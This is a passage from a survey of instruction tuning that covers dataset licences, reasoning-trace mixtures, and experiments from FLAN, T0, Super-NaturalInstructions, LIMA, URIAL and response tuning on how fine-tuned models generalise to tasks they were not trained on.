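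Kadasi and colleagues used four alternatives per example and tested the score on Alpaca, Dolly-15k and part of Natural Instructions. Training on the highest-scoring examples often gave better results than training on the text to which a base model assigns the highest probability, especially when they kept only a small fraction of the data. The trained models had about a billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not hold for large ones.

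### Licences and the outputs of proprietary models

OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic and Google have set similar restrictions. These terms affect any dataset that contains responses from these companies' models, whatever licence the dataset's creators chose. The table lists the licences of several corpora.

| Corpus | Source of the responses | Licence |
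|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT demonstrations | Contractors | Unpublished |
| Dolly-15k | Databricks employees | CC BY-SA 3.0, which allows commercial use |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use |
| Aya Dataset | Volunteers | Apache 2.0 |
| LIMA | Forum users and researchers | Non-commercial |
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 | Non-commercial |

Alpaca's developers ruled out commercial use because of OpenAI's terms and because Meta had licensed LLaMA only for research. Databricks had used the Alpaca data for its earlier Dolly model, and companies kept asking whether they could build products on that model. Databricks then made Dolly-15k to avoid the restrictions in OpenAI's terms.

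It is less clear whom such terms bind. They are a contract between a provider and its customers, so someone who downloads a published dataset may never have agreed to them. This question applies to the ShareGPT conversations, because one group of people generated the text and another trained on it.

The licences are often hard to establish. A templated collection can combine hundreds of datasets, each with its own conditions. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer project that Longpre helped to lead, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that licence information on popular hosting sites was missing more than 70% of the time and wrong more than 50% of the time.

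Some model developers have since permitted distillation. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, from July 2024, lets developers train other models on the model's outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and explicitly allowed distillation. Open projects could then collect long reasoning traces from a strong model without breaching its terms.

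### The first Tülu comparison

By mid-2023, developers could choose among a dozen open instruction datasets, but each team had tested its data differently. Yizhong Wang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), the paper that introduced Tülu. They fine-tuned the same LLaMA model on each of 12 datasets, using the same training set-up, and tested the results on factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, questions in several languages, and open-ended requests.

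No dataset was best at everything. Training on examples with worked reasoning steps gave the highest score in mathematics, while training on the Flan 2022 data gave the highest score on exam questions across many subjects. For open-ended requests, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. It chose the ShareGPT-trained model's answers about 70% of the time, but those of the models trained on Flan 2022 or Super-NaturalInstructions less than 5% of the time.

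The size of that gap is partly due to the judge, GPT-4, whose preferences correlated strongly with the number of different tokens in an answer. Models trained on templated data learn to give short answers. Even so, the comparison gave developers a good reason to mix sources, because a combination of human-written and generated datasets, which became the Tülu training data, had the best average performance. The best model on each test reached, on average, 87% of ChatGPT's performance and 73% of GPT-4's.

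### Current mixtures and reasoning traces

Tülu 3's instruction data kept much of this older material, including samples from FLAN, OpenAssistant and Aya, along with real conversations between users and GPT-4. Its developers then generated new data for skills that the public sources covered poorly. To keep a model from repeating the same few mathematics problems, they put a different short description of a person in each prompt and asked for a problem to suit that person.

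Since DeepSeek released R1, many mixtures have also included reasoning traces, where the response contains the working as well as the answer. For example, if the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", the response might multiply 17 by 20 to get 340 and 17 by 4 to get 68, add them, check the sum another way, and answer 408. Real traces can run to thousands of tokens and include false starts.

OpenThoughts, an open project, ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out how best to build such data. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha and colleagues describe the resulting set of 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in coding and 100,000 in science. Several results went against common practice:

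- QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the target tests.
- Questions from one or two good sources worked better than a broad mixture.
- Collecting up to 16 responses to the same question was an effective way to enlarge the dataset.
- Filtering out responses that appeared to be wrong brought no significant benefit.

The Olmo 3 developers included OpenThoughts data in the mixture for their own reasoning model.

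One possible reason a weaker model might teach better is that a student learns more from text close to what it would write itself. Yu and colleagues describe several methods based on this idea. One collects responses from several teachers and keeps those the student already considers most probable. Another has the student rewrite a reference solution in its own words and trains only on correct rewrites. They also cite an experiment in which reasoning paraphrased by a language model, sometimes with errors, worked better than reasoning constructed by hand. Since improbable tokens produce the strongest training signal, familiar wording may leave more of that signal for the reasoning itself.

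The best length for a trace is less settled. Yu and colleagues find that most studies favour longer traces, and one concludes that length matters more than the difficulty of the problem. Another finds that accuracy rises with length and then falls, and that the best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. These results can both hold if most experiments used traces shorter than the best length. They also suggest that developers may need to rebuild their data as base models improve.

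### Instruction pairs at pretraining scale

Even a few million examples are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. *FineInstructions* (2026), by Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, closes most of that gap by returning to templates. It turns real user queries into about 18 million templates, then matches these to documents from pretraining corpora. Each document supplies the details that fill a template's slots and the content of the answer, so the facts come from human writing instead of what a teacher model learned in training.

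This produces billions of pairs, enough to train a model from scratch on instructions and responses alone. With the same number of training tokens, models trained this way gave better free-form answers than models with ordinary pretraining.

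## Does training on many tasks help with tasks never seen?

Training on many tasks usually helps with tasks never seen. In experiments published between 2021 and 2023, models fine-tuned on dozens or hundreds of tasks did better, often by a large margin, on tasks kept out of training. However, researchers differed on what counted as a new task, and later work did not support an early finding that small models get worse.

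### FLAN's held-out clusters

Wei and colleagues sorted FLAN's 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. For each cluster they tested, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the same base model on only the other clusters.

FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, but the two models have different base models, so this result does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning. The count also uses, for each dataset, the template that scored best on a separate set of development examples. Comparing FLAN with its own base model is more informative. In the table, FLAN's scores are averages over several templates, and the few-shot prompts contained one to ten solved examples.

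| Test | Base model, zero-shot | Base model, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| German to English (BLEU) | 20.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| TriviaQA (% correct) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| ANLI round 1, inference (% correct) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| IMDB, sentiment of film reviews (% correct) | 76.9 | 83.3 | 94.1 |

On translation and trivia, FLAN did about as well without examples as the base model did with five or ten. The base model could evidently already translate and recall facts, and instruction tuning removed the need for examples. On inference and sentiment, FLAN without examples did better than the base model with them. The base model's zero-shot scores may be a little low, because Wei and colleagues tested it with prompts that OpenAI had optimised for GPT-3.

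Instruction tuning helped much less when the task was to complete a text. Seven of the tests of commonsense and coreference (working out what a pronoun or phrase refers to) had this form, and FLAN beat its base model on only three. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the score fell from 57.0% to 56.4%. Pretraining already trains the model to continue text, so an instruction to do so adds almost nothing.

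Wei and colleagues then varied the number of training clusters, the size of the model and the use of instructions.

**Number of clusters.** "Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" held out three task clusters, inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (answering from memory), and trained on between one and seven others. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. Clusters were always added in the same order, those with the most datasets first, so the experiment cannot show which cluster helped most.

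**Model size.** Instruction tuning raised the average score on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but lowered it for models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity, while a large model would have room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

To test whether training on many tasks would help just as much without instructions, researchers trained one model on only inputs and outputs, and another on inputs with a label such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]".

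| Training prompt | Test prompt | Average on four held-out clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Instruction | 55.2 |
| Label | Label | 47.0 |
| Label | Instruction | 46.6 |
| Bare input | Instruction | 37.3 |

The model trained on bare inputs had no instructions until the test, so the unfamiliar format may explain part of its deficit. The model that had labels in both training and testing did not have this disadvantage but was still 8 points behind.

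A similar test on dialogue tasks had more mixed results. In *InstructDial*, Gupta, Jiao and colleagues (2022) trained a 406-million-parameter model on dozens of dialogue tasks and tested it on six others. When they replaced the instructions with task names, the model's accuracy at choosing the most relevant of four replies fell from 66.7% to 23.0%, which is about chance. Its score for writing a reply from background information rose slightly, from 27.8 to 30.1. An instruction may matter less for writing a reply, which naturally continues a conversation, than for a task the model could not guess from the input.

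### T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions

Webson and colleagues trained a single model, T0, with four types of task held out, instead of training a separate model for each held-out type. The four were natural language inference, coreference, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). The researchers also excluded from T0's training every dataset on which OpenAI had tested GPT-3. T0, with 11 billion parameters, equalled or beat all sizes of GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

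The next table compares T0 with its base model, which is the same size and received the same prompts. It also includes a 3-billion-parameter version of T0. Each score is the median over several prompts, in per cent.

| Test | Type | Random guessing | Base model, 11B | T0, 3B | T0, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Inference | 50 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 |
| ANLI round 1 | Inference | 33 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 44.7 |
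| StoryCloze | Sentence completion | 50 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| Winogrande | Coreference | 50 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 |
| WiC | Word sense | 50 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 |

Before fine-tuning, the base model did no better than guessing on any of these tests. After fine-tuning, the larger T0 improved on all of them, but the gains ranged from 7 to 46 points.

Webson and colleagues reported medians because the wording of a prompt could change a score greatly. They gave GPT-3 ten differently worded prompts for RTE. One, which OpenAI had used in its own tests, scored 58.8%, and the other nine scored close to chance. Instructions can also lower a score. On HellaSwag, T0's median was 33.7% with instructions in the prompt, but it scored 57.9% when the researchers removed them and had the model continue the text.

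Wang and colleagues held out far more tasks when they trained Tk-Instruct on Super-NaturalInstructions. They reserved 12 categories containing 154 tasks, 119 of them in English. They then dropped every training task that came from the same source dataset as a test task. Otherwise, a model could be trained to write questions about a set of passages and then be tested on answering questions about the same passages.

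Tk-Instruct generated free-form answers, and a program scored them by ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording each answer shares with a reference answer.

| Model or method | ROUGE-L on 119 unseen English tasks |
|---|---|
| Copying the answer of an example in the prompt | 28.5 |
| Base model, 11B | 30.2 |
| T0, 11B | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT, 175B | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11B | 62.0 |
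| Base model fine-tuned on the test tasks themselves | 74.3 |

Training on other tasks closed about 72% of the gap between the base model and a model trained directly on the test tasks. The prompts contained a definition of the task and two solved examples, so the result is not zero-shot. A smaller Tk-Instruct with 3 billion parameters scored 54.3 when its training and test prompts had both, and 45.0 when they had only the definition.

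T0's result is surprising because it had generalised well in its own tests but barely beat its base model here. Wang and colleagues suspect that their long definitions differed too much from the short prompts in T0's training. Their experiments support this explanation: a 3-billion-parameter model trained on prompts with two examples and no definition scored 49.3 on prompts of that form, but only 22.4 when given a definition alone. A model can therefore learn to handle new tasks and still depend on a familiar style of instruction.

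### From 8 tasks to 1,873

Wang and colleagues found that performance on unseen tasks rose log-linearly with the number of training tasks, so each doubling brought roughly the same gain, up to their full set of 757 English tasks. Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5-large trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, almost the same as the 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on 128.

Longpre and colleagues extended the test with the Flan 2022 collection. They fine-tuned T5 models of five sizes on random selections of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on all 1,873 (elsewhere they count 1,836). Every selection included the same eight tasks, on which they measured held-in performance, meaning performance on tasks in the training data. They measured held-out performance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects.

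Scores on held-out tasks rose log-linearly with the number of training tasks, and only the smallest model's scores peaked before the largest number was reached. Scores on held-in tasks peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, although larger models peaked later and declined less. Adding some tasks evidently helps a model with those it is already learning, but adding too many seems to interfere with them. A developer who needs a model for a few known tasks should therefore use fewer training tasks than one who can't predict what users will ask.

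The number of tasks is only a rough measure of variety. Super-NaturalInstructions supplies more than 1,500 of the tasks in Flan 2022, but when Longpre and colleagues gave all sources equal weight and then left it out, the MMLU score fell by only 0.5 points, from 47.3 to 46.8. Leaving out the part of the P3 collection that was not already in the first FLAN data lowered the score by 2.6 points, though that part contains far fewer tasks. Longpre and colleagues warn that adding tasks beyond 1,800 may bring little benefit unless the new tasks are different and of good quality.

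Inverted tasks added useful variety without new data. The table shows how scores changed when Longpre and colleagues removed these tasks from the full collection. All scores are zero-shot and come from the 3-billion-parameter model. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult tasks that were also absent from training.

| Training data | Held-in tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 73.8 | 50.3 | 26.2 |
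| Flan 2022 without inversion | 73.8 | 41.7 | 18.4 |
| Flan 2021 | 68.4 | 41.4 | 28.1 |

Without inverted tasks, the large collection scored barely higher on MMLU than the original 62 datasets, which already included some inverted templates. Removing inversion did not change performance on held-in tasks, so a developer who tested only on those tasks would have seen no reason to include inverted ones.

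Mixing prompt formats helped too. When Longpre and colleagues removed few-shot prompts from training, the few-shot MMLU score fell from 52.4 to 38.7, and even the zero-shot score fell, from 50.3 to 47.3.

### The conflict over small models

Most later results contradict FLAN's experiment, which suggested that instruction tuning harms models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Wang and colleagues found that larger models did better on unseen tasks, but their 3-billion-parameter model still generalised well. Longpre and colleagues saw improvements on unseen tasks in T5 models with well under a billion parameters.

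T5-Base is far smaller than FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model, but its score on held-out tasks was still improving with more than 1,800 training tasks. This counts against the idea that 40 tasks exhaust a small model's capacity.

The studies differed in several other ways. Webson and colleagues point to two differences between T0 and the small FLAN models:

- **Architecture and pretraining.** FLAN's base models are decoder-only, like GPT-3, and learned only to predict the next token. T5 has a separate encoder that reads the prompt, and its pretraining first consisted of filling in missing stretches of text. Other experiments had found this a more effective way to pretrain.
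- **Prompts.** T0's templates were longer and more inventive. One presents the task of spotting duplicate questions as a request from an administrator of the website Quora who wants to merge posts.

The base model's initial performance may also matter. T0's base model was at chance on most tests, so fine-tuning had little to damage. FLAN's researchers also held out whole clusters of tasks, while Longpre and colleagues held out only particular benchmarks, which is an easier test. None of these studies varied one factor while keeping the others fixed, so they don't show which one caused the harm.

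A small model can generalise even if it is decoder-only. In 2024, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, two decoder-only models with about 7 billion parameters, on artificial rules. Both learned to apply rules that were not in the training data. FLAN's result is best read as a finding about one family of models and one set of training data from 2021.

### Tasks, wordings and examples

A collection can have a variety of tasks, of wordings for each task, or of examples of each task. Larger collections usually have more variety in all three, so the effects of each are hard to separate.

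Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, avoided this problem with an artificial exercise. Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, and the model must apply it to the first match in an input. For example, the rule "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a million examples each, varying only the number of rules those examples covered, and tested the models on 100,000 examples with new rules.

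Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised to new rules, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did. The change was abrupt, at around 400 rules. A model trained on 200 rules failed on new ones despite seeing 5,000 examples of each training rule, but a model trained on 10,000 rules succeeded after seeing only 100 examples of each.

Training on many rules was not enough if the rules were all alike. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models only on rules whose strings followed a pattern, such as repeated letters ("aaabbbccc"), a repeated block ("abcabc") or a block followed by its mirror image. A model trained on one pattern could apply new rules with the same pattern and the same number of repetitions, but its accuracy on less repetitive strings was zero. Combining the first two patterns did not help, but models trained on all three generalised to unrestricted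 strings if training covered more than 500 rules.

Real datasets also have many examples of some tasks and few of others. When a few rules supplied most of the examples, models trained on 1,000 rules got much worse because they had too few examples of the rest. Models trained on 10,000 rules or more got only slightly worse.

The exercise is much narrower than instruction tuning. Every rule requires the same operation, so the exercise is arguably a single task with many instructions. Learning to apply a new replacement rule is a smaller step than learning to translate after training on sentiment analysis. A longer version of the study, *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), goes slightly further. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral on 50,000 algebra problems, each of which gave a rule such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) and an expression to rewrite with it. The model had to work out which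 parts of the expression corresponded to a and b. Again, covering more rules with the same number of problems improved accuracy on new rules.

In experiments with real tasks, adding examples also helped less than adding tasks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, performance on unseen tasks stopped improving once training included 64 examples of each task. More examples made training longer and risked overfitting. For FLAN, increasing the number of datasets per cluster from one to four improved performance on held-out tasks by almost 10%, with the number of clusters unchanged.

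The evidence on prompt wordings is less consistent. Wei and colleagues trained models with one, four or ten templates per dataset and found almost no difference, though they had expected several templates to stop a model from overfitting to one wording. Webson and colleagues found that going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets and made scores vary less between test prompts on 7. Adding prompts for inverted and other altered tasks raised the median on 9, but these prompts add new tasks as well as new wordings. Webson and colleagues think their prompts may have helped more because they were more varied than those of Wei and colleagues.

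Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested the extreme case of training on a single wording. Choi fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using 10,000 examples with the same instruction, then tested them with ten paraphrases that were not in the training data. Choi measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1, across the ten paraphrases. Choi ran the experiment with both a short instruction and a longer one that defined relevance in detail.

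| Model | Sensitivity before fine-tuning | After training on the short instruction | After training on the detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Fine-tuning on a single wording of the instruction made the two smaller models 54% to 71% less sensitive to new wordings and raised their average scores. The 8-billion-parameter model was already fairly stable, and neither of its changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between its two fine-tuned versions was statistically significant, however, so the choice of training instruction can still matter.

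These models had been instruction-tuned, probably with many wordings, before Choi's training began. The experiment also tests paraphrases of a known task, not new tasks. It fits FLAN's finding that one template can be enough, but it does not show that a base model could learn to follow instructions from a single wording.

### How new were the unseen tasks?

The word "unseen" covers several standards.

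| Study | Kept out of training | What training could still include |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | The whole cluster being tested, and some closely related clusters | Clusters that draw on similar skills |
| T0 | Four task types and GPT-3's test datasets | Paraphrase detection, and questions that involve inference |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 12 categories and any task with the same source dataset | Related categories built from other datasets |
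| Flan 2022 | MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard | Other exam questions with multiple-choice answers |

The FLAN and T0 researchers disagreed about whether to train on paraphrase data before testing inference. If two sentences are paraphrases, each follows from the other, so practice at spotting paraphrases might also be practice at inference. Wei and colleagues therefore left paraphrase data out of FLAN's training when they tested inference. Webson and colleagues kept it in T0's training. They replied that one sentence can follow from another without the reverse being true, and that almost none of the true inferences in two of their test sets were also paraphrases. They also cited an experiment in which a model did worse at inference after first being trained on paraphrases.

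Question answering is harder to separate from other tasks, because a question can be about almost anything. Webson and colleagues acknowledge that some of their question-answering data may have tested inference or coreference, and that they could not inspect every dataset. The separation is weakest for Flan 2022. Its training data did not include MMLU, but one of its sources, P3, includes school science questions and reading exams. Flan 2022's gains on MMLU show that a model can apply what it learns to new subjects and questions, which is a weaker result than applying it to a new type of task.

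#### Answer options

Many of these tests also listed the possible answers, and FLAN had been trained to choose from such lists in other clusters. A list such as "yes, maybe, no" shows how many answers there are and what form they take, which is much of what is new in a new classification task. Gupta and colleagues also listed the options, but worried that a model would learn that every list contains a correct answer. They therefore made "none of the above" an option in 10% of the training examples for classification. Leaving it out made little difference to scores on their unseen tasks.

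T0's evaluation took the permitted answer to which the model gave the highest probability. This method can give credit for a correct answer that the model would not have written. Wang and colleagues required written answers because they considered this a more realistic test. The scoring method can change an experiment's conclusion. When Choi let the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 write its own label in a product-search test, fine-tuning on one of the instructions appeared to raise its sensitivity to wording from 0.0121 to 0.0171. When Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels instead, sensitivity hardly changed, from 0.0136 to 0.0138. The model had written a valid label more than 99% of the time, so badly formatted answers do not explain the difference.

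#### Pretraining data

A base model's pretraining data may include test questions from the web. Wei and colleagues searched FLAN's pretraining data for sequences of words from the tests, typically about 13 words long. Some tests overlapped almost completely; in the first round of ANLI, only 14 of the 1,000 examples had no matches. But 97% of the overlaps were in the background passage, which came from Wikipedia, and not in the statement the model had to judge. Across all the tests, FLAN did not score systematically worse on the examples without matches. Webson and colleagues found matches for 9% of HellaSwag's examples and for 5% of the statements to be judged in RTE.

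Such searches can find copied questions, but they can't show whether the model has met the same kind of task before. Webson and colleagues note that many websites list trivia questions followed by their answers, which is the training data one would collect for that task. FLAN's base model must have learned a good deal of French during pretraining to reach 34.7 BLEU with five examples. In this literature, an unseen task is one missing from the instruction data, and pretraining may have included plenty of examples of it.

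Deliberately unusual tests reduce this problem. Webson and colleagues tested T0 on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult, novel exercises that researchers wrote to probe language models. T0 scored higher than its base model on all 14. On logical deduction, where the model works out the order of objects from clues, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 55.4%. The improvement was less than 2 points on four tasks, including judging syllogisms.

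## Why does it generalise?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the gains on unseen tasks. They differ over what training adds to the base model.

| Explanation | What the model learns | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Task reading | To treat an instruction as the description of a task and work out what it asks for | Removing or garbling the training instructions should destroy most of the gain |
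| Answer form | What kind of output people want, such as one label from a list or a helpful reply of a few paragraphs | Training on the answers alone should work almost as well |
| Elicitation | To use, on request, abilities it already has from pretraining | A little data, or even a good prompt, should be enough, and training should add little where the base model lacks the ability |

More than one of these explanations can be true. To say whether a film review is positive, a model has to recognise the task, judge the review, and answer with one of the permitted words. It could learn any of these steps from instruction tuning if it had learned the others in pretraining.

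### Training with altered instructions

Kung and Peng tested the task-reading explanation by removing the meaning from the instructions. They trained 770-million-parameter Tk-Instruct models on Super-NaturalInstructions with either full or simplified task definitions. The simplified definition of a classification task only listed the permitted labels, and most other tasks had no definition. Models trained and tested with simplified definitions scored almost the same as models with full ones, with either 10 or 800 training examples per task.

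In another experiment, the solved example in each training prompt had a wrong answer in the correct format. With up to 50 training examples per task, the wrong answers barely affected performance on new tasks. With 200, models trained on correct examples did slightly better.

Kung and Peng then compared the models with random guessing on unseen classification tasks.

| Method | Outputs that are permitted labels | Correct answers |
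|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27% | 12.8% |
| Tk-Instruct, one training example per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random choice among the permitted labels | 100% | 42.6% |

The base model did worse than guessing because it usually wrote something other than a permitted label. Training on one example per task corrected this and raised accuracy to the level of guessing, so the first gains on classification came from learning the form of the answer. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%. Learning the form alone cannot explain the 9 points above guessing.

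The models may have relied on the prompt to work out the task more than the main result suggests. In the test of task definitions, the prompts also contained two solved examples. A model can often work out a task from such examples, so removing the definition left it with another source of information. When Kung and Peng put wrong examples in the test prompts, all the models got worse, so the models evidently used the examples.

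Two further results support this. T0 scored 34.0% on the classification tasks, below random guessing, but more than a third of its outputs were not permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the permitted labels, its score rose to 51.3%. They also tested Alpaca, which was trained on varied requests, with and without the full definitions. Without them, its classification score fell only from 45.1 to 41.7, but its score on tasks that require free-form text fell from 44.4 to 34.8. A model may be able to choose an answer from a list of labels alone, but it needs a description of the task to write free-form text.

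Newer and larger models also tolerate poor training instructions. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 123,000 examples. They damaged some or all of the instructions, for example by deleting or shuffling a quarter of the words or adding spelling mistakes. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on tests with undamaged instructions. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

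| Training | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 64.5 | 56.3 |
| Original instructions | 65.8 | 63.0 | 58.4 |
| All instructions damaged | 66.0 | 66.2 | 58.4 |

This is weak evidence against task reading. Most of the damaged instructions, such as "Translate sentence French", were still understandable. The untuned model also scored about as well as the tuned ones, so these tests could hardly have detected a loss of instruction following.

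### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis combines the answer-form and elicitation explanations. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, instruction tuning and training on feedback) teaches it which of the many formats it has seen to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a strong base model.

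They tested this prediction with LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on their 1,000 examples. On 300 prompts, crowdworkers rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and that of GPT-4 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. LIMA could hold a conversation although its training data contained no conversations, and adding 30 greatly improved this ability.

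Zhou and colleagues also graded LIMA's answers to 20 prompts unlike its training examples. They judged 45% excellent and another 35% acceptable, close to the results for prompts more like those examples.

The comparisons show that people liked LIMA's answers, but they don't show that LIMA would have learned nothing more from a larger dataset. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues note in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) that the instruction datasets with better results can be quite large and include reasoning chains and other behaviour thought to be rare in pretraining text.

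#### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how alignment changes a model's choice of individual tokens. They had a chat model answer questions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the model's base version the same question and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token.

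Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version. The token the chat model chose was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. In one example, a question about a dog breed, the base model already ranked the answer, "Chihuahua", first. The chosen tokens that the base model ranked low were mostly related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The differences were largest near the start of a response. The chat model had been through RLHF as well as SFT, but Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in two models trained only with SFT.

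This method makes the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model always continues the chat model's text. After the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model is likely to continue with an answer, but it might follow a bare question with more questions. Across the three pairs of models, the base model ranked the chat model's token below third place at 5% to 7% of positions. That is 10 to 14 tokens in a 200-token response, and changing any of them could change everything after it. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it can be hard to know which of the other moves to change.

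#### Prompting instead of training

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from base models without training them. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a helpful assistant and three example requests with answers before each new request, about 1,000 tokens in all. The example answers read like a chat assistant's, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. OpenAI's models rated the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The table gives the averages.

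| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the examples mattered a great deal. With ordinary examples in a plain style, Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18. The results support both the elicitation and answer-form explanations, at least for everyday requests to a strong base model. Lin and colleagues say tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents that carry out tasks. Their open models were weak at coding and mathematics with or without tuning.

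#### Problems with the hypothesis

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that neither LIMA nor URIAL establishes how much of alignment is superficial. Their experiments show that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, but leave open what else ordinary alignment teaches.

The hypothesis is also hard to test because its terms are vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters of the hypothesis have relied on three kinds of evidence that do not measure the same thing: that a few training examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is enough, and that a prompt is enough. Critics have been able to choose their own meanings for "knowledge" and "capabilities". The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity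 of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Training on some reasoning traces improves models even in domains the traces do not cover. This could count as a new capability or as a better format for using old ones, depending on how "capability" and "format" are defined, so the vagueness of these terms is a practical problem.

### New facts in the training data

If instruction tuning mainly elicits knowledge already in the model, new facts in the training data should help little. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning or Self-aligning?* with multiple-choice questions on medicine, history, engineering and law. They first used few-shot prompts to get each base model's answer to every question, then built three training sets of equal size.

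| Training set | Questions | Target answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonious | Those the base model answered correctly | Correct |
| Incompatible | Those it answered wrongly | Correct |
| Self-aligning | The same as in the incompatible set | The base model's own wrong answers |

They trained three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, adding an equal amount of general instruction data to each set. Models trained on the harmonious set did best, beating those trained on the incompatible set by about 11 points on new questions from the same source and about 15 points on other subjects.

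The self-aligning result is more surprising. Models trained on wrong answers outscored models trained on correct answers to the same questions, by an average of 5 points on questions from the same source and 7 points on other subjects. Because the training questions were identical, their difficulty cannot explain the gap.

Another experiment suggests that the harm came from the conflict with what the model already knew. Ren and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the facts needed for each question in the incompatible set and added them to the prompt. The model could then find the answer there instead of memorising it. For Llama 2 13B, the average score rose from 36.4% to 45.8%.

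The incompatible set is an extreme case, however, because its target answers always differed from the base model's. Training may therefore have taught the model to avoid its own first choice. That would also explain why Mistral 7B, after training on the history questions, answered only 29% of other history questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Real datasets mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, and in these experiments a mixture of incompatible and self-aligning examples usually worked better than either alone.

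Ren and colleagues conclude that good instruction tuning keeps a model's knowledge consistent. Their evidence for this is that fine-tuned models tended to score higher when their rankings of the answers stayed closer to the base model's. The correlation was strong for Mistral 7B (about 0.8) but not statistically significant for Llama 2 7B. All the tests were multiple choice, so they do not show whether a model can learn to use new facts in longer answers.

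### Training without instructions

Response tuning is a more direct test of task reading. It uses the same demonstrations as instruction tuning but leaves out the instructions. Instruction tuning raises p(y | x), the probability of response y given instruction x. Response tuning raises only p(y), so the model is trained on good responses without the requests they answer.

Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B on the responses in the LIMA data, without the instructions. They compared these models with versions trained on the full instruction-response pairs, using AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges which of two answers to a user's request is better. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. Against the versions trained on pairs, the response-tuned models won 43.3% (Llama) and 43.7% (OLMo) of the time, while the base models won 2.4% and 4.7%.

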